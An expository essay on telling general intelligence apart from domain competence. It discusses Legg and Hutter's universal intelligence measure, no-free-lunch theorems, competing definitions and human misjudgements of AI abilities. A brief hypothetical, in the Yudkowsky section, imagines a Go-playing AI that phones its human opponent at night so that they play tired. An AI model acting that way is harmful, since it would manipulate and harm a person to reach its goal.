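# Telling general intelligence apart from competence in particular domains

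## What is claimed when an agent is called intelligent

Someone who calls an agent highly intelligent may mean that it does well in one domain, such as chess or medical diagnosis, or that it does well in many. They may also mean that it learns new tasks quickly, or that it achieves its goals and survives. People make all four claims about other people, animals and AI systems, usually without saying which they mean, and good evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for another.

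General intelligence is a cognitive ability that serves an agent in many domains, including unfamiliar ones. An agent can succeed in a particular domain without it, through long practice or because evolution or a designer built in the skill. Someone who wants to know whether a person, a crow or a language model is generally intelligent first has to work out whether its successes are evidence of general intelligence or only of skill in particular domains.

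### Agents, tasks and domains

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A person, a bacterium, and a chess program that takes in a position and returns a move are all agents. AI researchers often want a narrower definition but don't agree on one. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. They quote OpenAI's "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and a wording from Anthropic that stresses the system's control over how it does the work. One advantage of the broad definition is that it leaves open whether an agent is autonomous or can learn, where a narrower one would assume both.

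The environment is whatever lies outside the agent and can affect it or be affected by it. A task is a piece of work with a standard of success, such as winning a particular game or naming the disease on a scan. A domain is a group of tasks that draw on much the same knowledge and skills. The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of choice. For example, a school may teach mathematics as one subject that a mathematician would divide into dozens. A goal is an outcome that the agent works towards. A bacterium has goals only in a weak sense, and biologists count survival and reproduction as success whether or not a cell can want anything.

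Performance is how well an agent does at a task on a particular occasion, which can understate or overstate its ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a child who fails a test of whether she grasps that other people can hold false beliefs, because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. A language model can fail the same test because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the capacity. An agent can also succeed only because it has memorised the answers. For that reason the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, whose definition *Just aware enough* (2026) reports, credit a model with a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tries", under suitable conditions and not by coincidence. Domain competence, likewise, means reliable success at the tasks of one domain, however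 the agent acquired it.

### Four agents, each good at something different

Stockfish is a free chess engine. Its developers describe version 18 as stronger than any human, even on old hardware. Version 19 wins more than three times as many pairs of games against version 18 as it loses, according to Stockfish's release notes. Few programs show purer domain competence, but Stockfish's is limited to chess. If version 19 receives an invalid position or command, it prints an error message and shuts down. That is a sensible design decision and not a defect in its chess, but nobody would expect such a program to try draughts instead. It also learns slowly. The developers trained its neural network on hundreds of billions of positions, and a person looking at one position a second would need thousands of years to see them all.

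The opposite case is an assistant that does many simple things and no hard ones. It drafts a polite letter, sums up a meeting and converts a recipe to metric units, but fails at anything that calls for a trained professional. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grading scheme with a category for roughly this kind of system. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, they rated ChatGPT and Gemini "emerging AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better, across a wide range of nonphysical tasks. That rating was for the models of 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The decision to grade breadth and level of performance separately has lasted better. A reader's comment on the essay *Disentangling competence and intelligence* also separates the two, using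 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as the example of a very narrow and very strong agent.

Young children know little but learn quickly. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that they are primed to learn fast and flexibly, and that the same rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. On a test of what she can do today, a three-year-old would lose to the assistant in almost every domain, and she depends on adults to survive, but she is improving rapidly. *Knowledge, reasoning and superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes skill at novel problems partly to relevant knowledge and partly to the flexible thinking that applies it, and the child mostly lacks the knowledge. Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, arguing that different problems need different abilities, some of which conflict. One can accept that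 learning and planning conflict without accepting her conclusion.

*The Passive Yet Successful Way of Planktonic Life* (Hahn, Scheuerl and colleagues, 2012) describes a population of *Polynucleobacter* bacteria in a pond of 200 square metres in the Austrian Alps. The pond is under ice for up to half the year. Its water ranges from 0.1 to 21.3°C and its oxygen from none to well above saturation, and on summer days it separates into warm and cool layers that mix again overnight. The bacteria can't swim, don't signal to one another and have relatively few genes for relaying signals from their surroundings. Yet they were found in all but one of 45 samples over seven years, and in the ice-free months they made up about 11% of the pond's bacterial cells. Hahn and colleagues attribute this success to a small genome and a passive way of life, and their explanation does not involve learning. Whether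 single cells can learn is an old dispute, which *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) has reopened for *Paramecium*, a far larger and more complex organism.

The word "survives" describes the bacterium's lineage, though, rather than the individual agent, whose life is short and dangerous. When Hahn and colleagues measured predation, single-celled grazers were removing 33% of the pond's bacteria every day. At that rate, a given cell has about a 6% chance of escaping them for a week. The population persists because the cells divide fast enough to replace the dead.

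### What goes wrong when one claim stands in for another

None of the four claims entails the next. Domain competence is a success rate on one group of tasks, which doesn't determine the success rate on any other group. Success across many domains describes what an agent can do now, whereas quick learning describes how its abilities change, and two agents with identical scores may have reached them in very different ways. Survival depends on the environment as much as on the agent.

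*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that detects pneumonia well on chest scans, and users who therefore assume that it is good at diagnosis. The model may fail on rarer diseases, unusual presentations or scans from a different population of patients. The paper calls the users' inference a fallacy of composition, because they project competence at one part of the work onto the whole. The mistake is easy to make because reading another kind of scan looks like the same job to a person, but the model may need quite different training data to do it.

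The same inference often works with people. A doctor who reads chest scans well has been through medical school and is probably decent at diagnosis. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites research in which subjects guessed an agent's performance on one task from its performance on another. They did this well for humans but badly for language models. In the experiments behind *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants still expected an AI's different abilities to go together after seeing evidence that they didn't.

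Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied how people judge what an AI can do and how those judgements affect their decisions to use it. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. The model got 82% right against 67% for the average person, but its success on a problem was uncorrelated with how hard people found it. Participants asked to predict how the model would do still expected it to fail where people fail. The researchers then assembled an easy set of problems, on which people succeeded 78% of the time, and a hard set, on which they succeeded 23% of the time. The model succeeded 66% of the time on both. The best policy is to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the model, which yields 72% overall if the sets are of equal size. Giving everything to the model yields 66%. After sixty rounds of practice, 34% of participants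 still gave everything to the model when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when it was presented as a plain black box. These groups had fewer than sixty people each, and ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but the result concerns how people judge a model.

A more capable agent can even do worse in use than a less capable one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write performance in use as

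Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)),

where t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the share of x among the questions that people choose to give to f. They then describe two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else. The other can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the limits of the weaker model gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. The same user decides that the stronger model is "good at maths" and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three come in equal numbers, a third of its answers are wrong. Its t is at least as high on every question, and its h is worse.

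Confusing other senses of intelligence leads to other mistakes. A manager who has watched an assistant handle twenty kinds of office chore may mistake breadth for depth and give it the company's tax appeal. People who predict quick learning from a high exam score mistake present skill for a rate of learning. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that tests such as the bar exam can't distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. An employer who hires a bright novice and leaves her unsupervised on the first day makes the reverse mistake. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) recounts a remark made to Patel that, if intelligence means achieving one's goals, the most intelligent people alive are the heads of the great powers. Their offices and armies surely account for some of what they achieve.

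The term AGI is ambiguous in the same way. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects definitions of it. OpenAI's is based on whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. François Chollet's is based on skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill an agent gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. Two people using different definitions could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

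### Whether greater intelligence helps an agent survive

"Intelligent" might mean able to survive. If intelligence is instead a cognitive ability, it is an open question whether having more of it keeps an agent alive longer or only makes the agent respond to more of what happens around it. Science News' *Whether for brains or bacteria, intelligence is all about food* describes intelligence as being all about enhancing the ability to survive, but then observes that bacteria are the most successful survivors in the history of evolution, at least by population.

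Bacteria show that more sensitivity to events isn't automatically better, though they can't settle the question, since counting their sensors doesn't measure intelligence. *Prochlorococcus* is probably the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth. Yet the strain that Zinser, Lindell and colleagues (2009) studied in *Choreography of the Transcriptome, Photophysiology, and Cell Cycle of a Minimal Photoautotroph* has only five sensor kinases, proteins that detect a signal and pass it on, considerably fewer than other bacteria have. Still, 80% of its genes rise and fall in activity with the cycle of day and night, so it tracks the one large event that comes every day but has little machinery for tracking others.

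That economy becomes a weakness when the rest starts to matter. *Prochlorococcus* long ago shed genes for coping with stress and can't get them back as the oceans warm, according to the University of Washington's *Ocean warming puts vital marine microbe at risk* (2025). SAR11, a group that can make up 40% of marine bacterial cells, saved energy in a similar way, and many of its members lack the usual genes for controlling cell division. USC Dornsife News' *One of Earth's most abundant organisms is surprisingly fragile* reports that when conditions changed, cells kept copying their DNA without dividing properly, swelled and eventually died, even with plenty of food.

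The *Polynucleobacter* of the Alpine pond do well with little sensing even though their surroundings change by the hour, so a changing environment does not always make sensing useful. The value of information about a change presumably depends on whether the agent could do anything useful in response.

### The order in which to judge

A careful judge first asks which of the four claims the speaker is making, and whether it is about the cell or the population, the model alone or the model with its tools. The judge then asks which tasks and conditions the speaker has in mind, because "does well" means little without them. The next questions are whether the success is reliable and where it came from, since practice, built-in skill, borrowed resources and quick learning can all produce the same score. Only then is it worth asking whether a general ability lies behind the success. Survival comes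 last, because it can only be judged for a named environment and a stretch of time. For example, SAR11 looks close to unbeatable in stable, nutrient-poor water, but its numbers often fall in the late stages of a plankton bloom, when food is plentiful.

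## Choosing a definition of intelligence

One loose definition of general intelligence is a cognitive ability that serves an agent in many domains, including unfamiliar ones. This leaves open how many domains are enough, whether stored knowledge is part of the ability, and whether an agent with unlimited computing power is as intelligent as one that achieves the same performance with limited computing power. Researchers answer these questions differently, and their answers determine whether a chess computer, a honeybee or a student with a trained memory counts as intelligent.

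In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions, which describe how people already use a word, from working definitions, which a researcher adopts for a purpose. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Wang asks that a working definition stay close to ordinary use, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. These requirements conflict, so any choice is a compromise. A definition still fails if it excludes the average human being, because it then strays too far from ordinary use, or if it includes an ordinary sorting program, because it is then too broad to be useful.

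### Achieving goals in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and found that they share the idea of an individual succeeding at some goal in surroundings it doesn't fully know. They concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition can apply to any kind of agent because it doesn't refer to brains or language. It also doesn't require particular faculties, such as reasoning or planning. These matter only insofar as they help the agent achieve its goals, so a machine that got the same results by other means would count as equally intelligent.

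A single success is weak evidence of intelligence, though. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note a sensible player has worked this out and says yes, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A dim player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. The sensible player still chose better, given what either of them could know, so intelligence should be judged by the success one could expect in advance.

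Their formula for the "universal intelligence" Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over environments μ. The agent π is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action. Each environment μ is a rule that answers the agent's actions with observations and a reward, which is a number. Goals enter through the reward: if an environment pays out for checkmate, the goal there is to win at chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total can't exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

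K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit.

The weights have to be unequal because the sum covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, and infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an IQ test, the accepted next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under their weights, an agent that bets on simple patterns does well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's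 razor as a reason for the weights.

A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine a complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. It gets a tiny weight because it is complex, even though an agent that does nothing would get a perfect score in it.

### A specialist against a broad agent

Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs were 2, 3 and 5 bits long. A specialist earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others. A broad agent earns 0.6 in each.

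| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist | Broad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Third | 5 bits | 0.031 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total with Legg and Hutter's weights | | | 0.25 | 0.244 |
| Average with equal weights | | | 0.33 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores slightly higher than the other agent with Legg and Hutter's weights and much lower with equal weights, though neither agent has changed. A second specialist, perfect in the third environment and useless elsewhere, would be just as narrow as the first but would total 0.03. A single score combines how well an agent performs with how widely it performs well, and the weights determine how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

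This affects Legg and Hutter's own example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. They argue that it has very low universal intelligence because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked, and usually repeats them, would score higher. That ranking seems right, but it depends partly on the complexity of chess, which is unrelated to how narrow Deep Blue is. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects more generally that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that are simpler.

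The weights also depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the shortest program has to run. Choosing this machine is like choosing a programming language, since something that takes one command in one language may take a page in another. The choice can change K by only a limited number of bits, because a translating program of fixed length converts any program for one machine into a program for the other. But K appears in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. A much smaller difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on a second machine the first environment takes 3 bits and the second takes 2. No program's length has changed by more than one bit, but the specialist's total drops to 0.125 while the broad agent's stays at 0.244, so the broad agent now scores higher.

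Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change with the choice of machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines were simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be when any machine is allowed. The paper considers AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run and that has the highest possible universal intelligence by construction. Leike and Hutter took an arbitrary computable policy and built an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They then chose a machine that gives this environment far more weight than all the rest. Under those weights, the agent does best by following the policy unless the policy's expected future reward is already very low.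 A suitable choice of machine can therefore bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum score, and can bring the original AIXI, which was built for a different machine, arbitrarily close to the minimum.

These machines are contrived, and no one would pick them in good faith, but there is no agreed rule for excluding them. One could require that some standard machine be able to simulate the chosen one with a short program, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. An author who ranks agents by universal intelligence should therefore state the reference machine used, or show that the ranking holds under other reasonable ones.

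The definition is also difficult to apply in practice, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The definition is still useful because it makes the weighting of tasks explicit, which most comparisons do not. Anyone who averages scores over a set of tasks has chosen weights, usually without defending them.

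### Novel goals

Legg and Hutter don't require that the goals be new to the agent, so an agent could in principle do well with built-in answers. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, do require novelty. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully through perception and cognition. Their definition for artificial systems is the same, except that computational algorithms replace perception and cognition. They specify maximal capacity because people don't always use their full ability. The correlation between intelligence and how much intellectual activity people typically engage in is only about 0.45.

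On this account, intelligence is distinct from achievement and expertise. Achievement is how far a person has realized their potential in one domain through instruction or practice. Expertise is an exceptionally high level of mastery in a domain after extensive practice. By these definitions, a bar exam measures achievement because the candidates have studied for it. Intelligence helps people achieve, but scores on intelligence and achievement tests share less than half of their variance.

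Gignac and Szodorai's best illustration is a memory task. A typical adult can repeat back a sequence of about seven digits. Two college students, DD and SF, practised for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits. After another 350 hours, DD reached 106. In later research, which Gignac and Szodorai also cite, training on digits didn't improve people's memory for letters, and training with digits on a screen didn't carry over to spoken digits. Domain competence can evidently grow enormously while the general ability behind it, if there is one, stays the same. Someone who saw only DD's final performance might therefore mistake a trained skill for a prodigious general memory.

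Novelty is a hard criterion to apply. Gignac and Szodorai want test-takers to have had no exposure to the task, but they illustrate objective scoring with a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous", which nobody can answer without having met the word. The form of the question may be new, but answering it takes prior knowledge, and most real problems mix new and familiar elements in this way. Judging novelty for an AI system also requires knowing what was in its training data, which the developer may not disclose. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the AI systems of early 2024 showed achievement and perhaps expertise, with much less evidence of intelligence. Later models need a new assessment.

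Even so, theirs is probably the most useful definition to start from for separating general intelligence from domain competence, because applying it means looking at how the agent came by its success. They are less convincing when they reject adaptation as a mark of intelligence. Their counterexamples are skin that tans in the sun and birds that migrate partly by instinct. These count against the bare idea of adapting to one's surroundings, which hardly anyone defends.

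### Adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources

Wang defends a much narrower definition, in which intelligence is an information-processing system's ability to adjust to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited computing power, has to act before it has considered everything, and faces problems it has no ready solution for. Tanning skin doesn't qualify, and neither does a bird to the extent that it follows a built-in route. A sorting program doesn't qualify either, because it has all it needs for every list it receives.

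Legg and Hutter had already replied to an earlier version. They call the mention of limited resources "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if every possible agent has limited resources, but if some future computer escaped those limits, it would be odd to deny that such an extremely capable machine was intelligent. They add that no one would consider a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

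The rat example shows that people don't rank intelligence by efficiency. Wang's definition doesn't require them to, because it treats the shortage of resources as a condition the agent works under, not a quantity it has to minimise. The reply about unlimited computers is better, and it exposes a real disagreement. AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's measure, but by Wang's definition it isn't intelligent at all, since it never has to work with limited computing resources. Someone who wants to know how minds work, or how to build one, has to consider how sparingly an agent must use its resources, though someone who wants to predict what the agent will accomplish can reasonably ignore this.

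Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, test Wang's definition with two cases that they think it wrongly excludes. The first is the "resilient expert", an agent with so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it hardly ever runs short. A honeybee, for example, navigates by landmarks and the sun's position. When clouds hide the sun, it can use the polarisation of the light, and it also tracks its own speed and direction. It rarely lacks anything as a navigator, yet Crosby and Shevlin are inclined to call it intelligent. Wang had partly anticipated this objection by saying that the shortage his definition requires applies to an agent's situation as a whole, not to every task. They answer that one can imagine an expert with plenty of everything in every domain.

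The second case is the "fragile genius", a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably get food, clothes or even the materials for composing. Without people to help, the composer doesn't adapt. Crosby and Shevlin keep Wang's theme but propose to give more weight to success at complex tasks. They don't want success alone to count as intelligence, because nematode worms and shellfish also thrive with simple goals in stable environments.

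Both cases show that people apply the word "intelligent" to impressive domain competence. This counts against Wang's definition as a description of ordinary use, but much less if the aim is to define general intelligence, since the bee's abilities are for navigation and the composer's are for music. The composer may not even be a counterexample. Existing knowledge doesn't contain the next symphony, so writing it probably involves a good deal of adapting with insufficient knowledge, though perhaps only within music.

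### What people have and chimpanzees lack

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" for whatever set of factors lets humans learn domains for which evolution gave them no special preparation, and he leaves open what those factors are. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, each by instinct. Humans have neither instinct, but a person who has seen a hive and a dam can picture an enormous dam with a honeycomb frame inside it. The factors must also explain why humans master a far wider variety of domains than chimpanzees, which share about 95% of our DNA and have brains about a third the size of ours. The ability isn't perfectly general, since people learn to walk far more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is the simpler task by any objective standard.

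Yudkowsky distinguishes this kind of intelligence from IQ. The g factor, the single dimension that best summarises people's scores on different mental tests, describes differences among humans. He compares studying it to trying to build the first aeroplane by measuring which pigeons fly best, instead of asking how birds fly at all. If everyone had the same test scores, there would be no g factor to find, but the gap in intelligence between people and chimpanzees would be just as wide.

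General intelligence in this sense also differs from human-level ability. A mind could lack our inherited talents for throwing stones and outwitting rivals, do worse than us overall, and still be able to learn almost anything. To illustrate generality, Yudkowsky imagines a machine whose goal is to win a game of Go. A program limited to Go would search for good moves. A general one might learn that its opponent is human, that humans play badly when tired, and that telephones wake them, and then call in the middle of the night, a plan that requires all three facts.

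Culture confounds the comparison with chimpanzees, because much of what humans can do today is the work of earlier generations. Crosby and Shevlin remark that without inherited knowledge and technology most of us would struggle to get food, build shelter or treat an injury. Yudkowsky's definition is compatible with this, because the ability to take in inherited knowledge is plausibly part of what sets humans apart. But the gap in achievements must overstate the gap between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain, and we have only one species of this kind to learn from.

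### One capacity or many

All these definitions assume that intelligence is something fairly unified. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the strong form of this assumption intelligence realism. Realists hold that intelligence is a single universal capacity, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to its setting, with no common scale. Some pluralists add that an agent's body is part of its intelligence, as with the octopus, which does much of its neural processing in its arms.

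Desert ants track how far and in which direction they have walked, and use this to find their way home across featureless ground. In a forest, landmarks would serve them better. A realist says that an ant and a human navigator solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. A pluralist replies that this shared problem exists only in the description an observer has imposed on two unlike creatures.

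The two sides therefore interpret the same evidence differently. As language models get larger, their performance improves smoothly on many kinds of task. Realists see this as progress towards one general capacity, while pluralists think developers are getting better at the particular benchmarks they target. When a model fails at long-term planning, realists see an engineering problem that more training will fix, and pluralists see a sign that the model works in a fundamentally different way from a person. If an ability such as arithmetic appears suddenly at a certain size, realists tend to think the jump is real, whereas pluralists suspect that scoring against a pass mark makes gradual improvement look abrupt.

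Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the split with a 2023 paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 and a sceptical essay by Melanie Mitchell. The pairing is loose because Mitchell's essay dates from 2021 and can't have been a response to GPT-4. Evidence could still bear on the dispute. Realism would become more plausible if training in one domain regularly improved performance in domains that had little in common with it, and pluralism would if gains were mostly limited to the trained domain, as DD's were. Neither result would be decisive, because a pluralist can always look for hidden overlap between the domains, and a realist can blame the training.

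Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own setting is a kind of intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes one from another. They suggest that a pluralist might do better to ask how dangerous an agent is to others, or how efficient it is in its environment. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) similarly proposes evaluating the generality of AI models, meaning their performance across a broad range of tasks, instead of their intelligence.

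Many researchers hold a view in between. One can believe in a single underlying capacity and still test each domain separately, because no trustworthy overall measure exists. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) offers a single criterion but applies it to one concept at a time. An agent meets the criterion if it can take examples of a concept and produce more that a judge can't tell from the originals. Most of what Ng calls intelligence is competence in particular domains. Ng's example is a pigeon that learns within a month to classify slides of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy. The pigeon is highly intelligent about those slides, though it can't write code. An agent doesn't have to learn to qualify, so a language model with frozen parameters can also be intelligent in Ng's sense.

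### Recognising which definition an author is using

Authors who don't define intelligence still assume a definition, which, as Wang observes, shows in their goals, methods and standards of evaluation. An author who ranks systems by their average score on many benchmarks is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, and the reader should ask how the benchmarks are weighted. An author who carefully checks whether the test questions were in the training data cares about novelty. Reporting how many examples or how much computing an agent needed suggests Wang's definition, or François Chollet's, which is based on how efficiently a system learns. The phrase "more intelligent at translation" usually means only competence in that domain. A writer who treats intelligence as skill in choosing means to ends, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does, will say little about what the ends are.

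If the choice is still unclear, testing the definitions on a few difficult cases might settle it. One is whether DD is more intelligent after 600 hours of practice. Another is whether a frozen model that answers almost everything correctly is intelligent. Ng would say it is, but Wang's definition excludes it because it can no longer adapt.

A reader can check whether an author has changed definitions by replacing the word "intelligent" with the stated definition wherever it occurs. Suppose an essay defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, reports that a model beats most lawyers on the bar exam, and concludes that the model, being more intelligent than they are, would outmanoeuvre them in a negotiation. After the substitution, the essay is claiming that a high exam score shows an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score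 doesn't show this, because it is evidence of achievement in only one domain, and the conclusion about negotiation depends on the broader ability.

A change of definition over the years is harder to judge. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that chess stood for thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then suddenly mattered less. A critic who had defined intelligence as whatever it takes to win at chess, and dropped that definition when a machine won, changed the standard unfairly. Another critic might have valued chess only as evidence of a general ability, and learned from Deep Blue that fast search can win without that ability. This second critic kept the definition and gave up a bad test. To tell the two apart, a reader can ask whether the critic explains the old test's failure in terms of the original definition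 and will say in advance what result would count next time.

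## Stating the range of tasks and measuring one agent's generality

An agent is general if it succeeds across some range of tasks, so whether it counts as general can depend on the range chosen. The chess engine Stockfish handles practically any legal chess position, so it is general over chess positions, but not over board games, because it can't play the others. People rarely state the range because they usually have ordinary human activities in mind.

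Legg and Hutter took the range of tasks to be every environment a computer could simulate. More recent proposals use a smaller range. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the abilities of a well-educated adult and divides them into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, following an established psychological model of how human abilities group together. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also starts from a list of human cognitive abilities, and criticizes earlier benchmarks for omitting some of them. Neither proposal gives a system credit for abilities that people lack, such as a bat's echolocation.

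### The no-free-lunch theorem

One might hope to avoid choosing a range by including every possible problem and counting them all equally. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, showed that this makes all agents of a certain kind equally good. They studied search algorithms, which look for good values of an unknown function. The function assigns a value to each point in a finite set. The algorithm picks a point, sees its value, and uses everything it has seen so far to pick the next point, never one it has already tried. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, the theorem states that

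Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over all possible functions f, m is the number of points tried, and d is any sequence of values the algorithm might have seen. It follows that the two algorithms have the same average performance by any measure that depends only on the values found.

A small example shows why. Suppose each of three boxes may or may not hold a prize, which gives eight possible arrangements. An agent may open two boxes and wants to find at least one prize. If it opens the left box and then the middle one, it succeeds in six of the eight arrangements. Any other plan also succeeds in six. Using the first result to choose the second box doesn't help, because when the first box is empty, each of the others holds a prize in half of the remaining arrangements. Wolpert and Macready point out that, likewise, when the aim is to find a high value, an algorithm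 that keeps moving uphill does no better on average than one that keeps moving downhill.

All this depends on weighting every function equally. Past experience is then worthless. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example that, after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky would be just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) adds that the vast majority of functions are nearly random, so equal weights mostly reward success at problems with no pattern to find.

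The tie can disappear as soon as the weights change. Suppose exactly one of the three boxes holds a prize, and it is never the left one but is equally likely to be either of the others. Opening the middle and right boxes then always works, while opening the left and middle boxes works half the time. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that for a finite set of equally likely functions, all algorithms tie if and only if shuffling any function's values among its points always produces a function in the set. Real problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, neighbouring points in a mountain range tend to have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would usually remove that similarity.

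The theorem may still be relevant to the real world. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that the theorems were never meant to recommend weighting all problems equally, but he argues that rejecting equal weights doesn't by itself justify any particular algorithm. An algorithm does well to the extent that it matches the problems it meets, so its defender has to say something about what those problems are like. Wolpert then averages over all possible ways of weighting the problems, and the algorithms tie again. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) discusses an earlier version of this argument and answers that one can ask for a reason to postulate any such distribution. That seems right, since treating all weightings alike is as much an assumption as treating all problems alike.

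The theorem therefore rules out an agent that beats the others on average when all conceivable problems are weighted equally, but it allows for one that does well across everything people care about, or even across everything with a discoverable pattern.

### Whether humans are general

The theorem came up in a public argument in December 2025. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that humans only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the reply by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but said the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough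 time, memory and data.

LeCun made his side of the argument at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, written with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and published in February 2026. They argue that evolution fitted humans to the tasks that mattered for survival. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier for computers. Even Magnus Carlsen, often called the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with a modern program. In their view, humans look general because we define generality by what humans can do.

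They reply to Hassabis that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant. Even if the brain could compute anything under ideal conditions, which they don't think is obvious, a real brain has limited memory, time and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

The first half of this answer is strong. Hassabis appeals to the Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. But a laptop with unlimited storage would also meet that standard before anyone had installed software on it, so if this were enough for generality, the laptop would be as general as a person. Carrying out a program also isn't the same as learning one. With enough paper, a patient clerk could work through a chess engine's calculations by hand, but that wouldn't mean the clerk could have discovered the program from experience.

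The second half, about the tiny sliver, would apply to any agent. There are more possible pictures made of 300 black or white dots than atoms in the observable universe. Each way of assigning yes or no to all of these pictures is a different function, and nobody could even store a typical function of this kind. By this standard a person, a cat and a chess program all handle practically nothing, so the standard can't show that people are specialised in the way a chess program is. It counts all functions equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem does.

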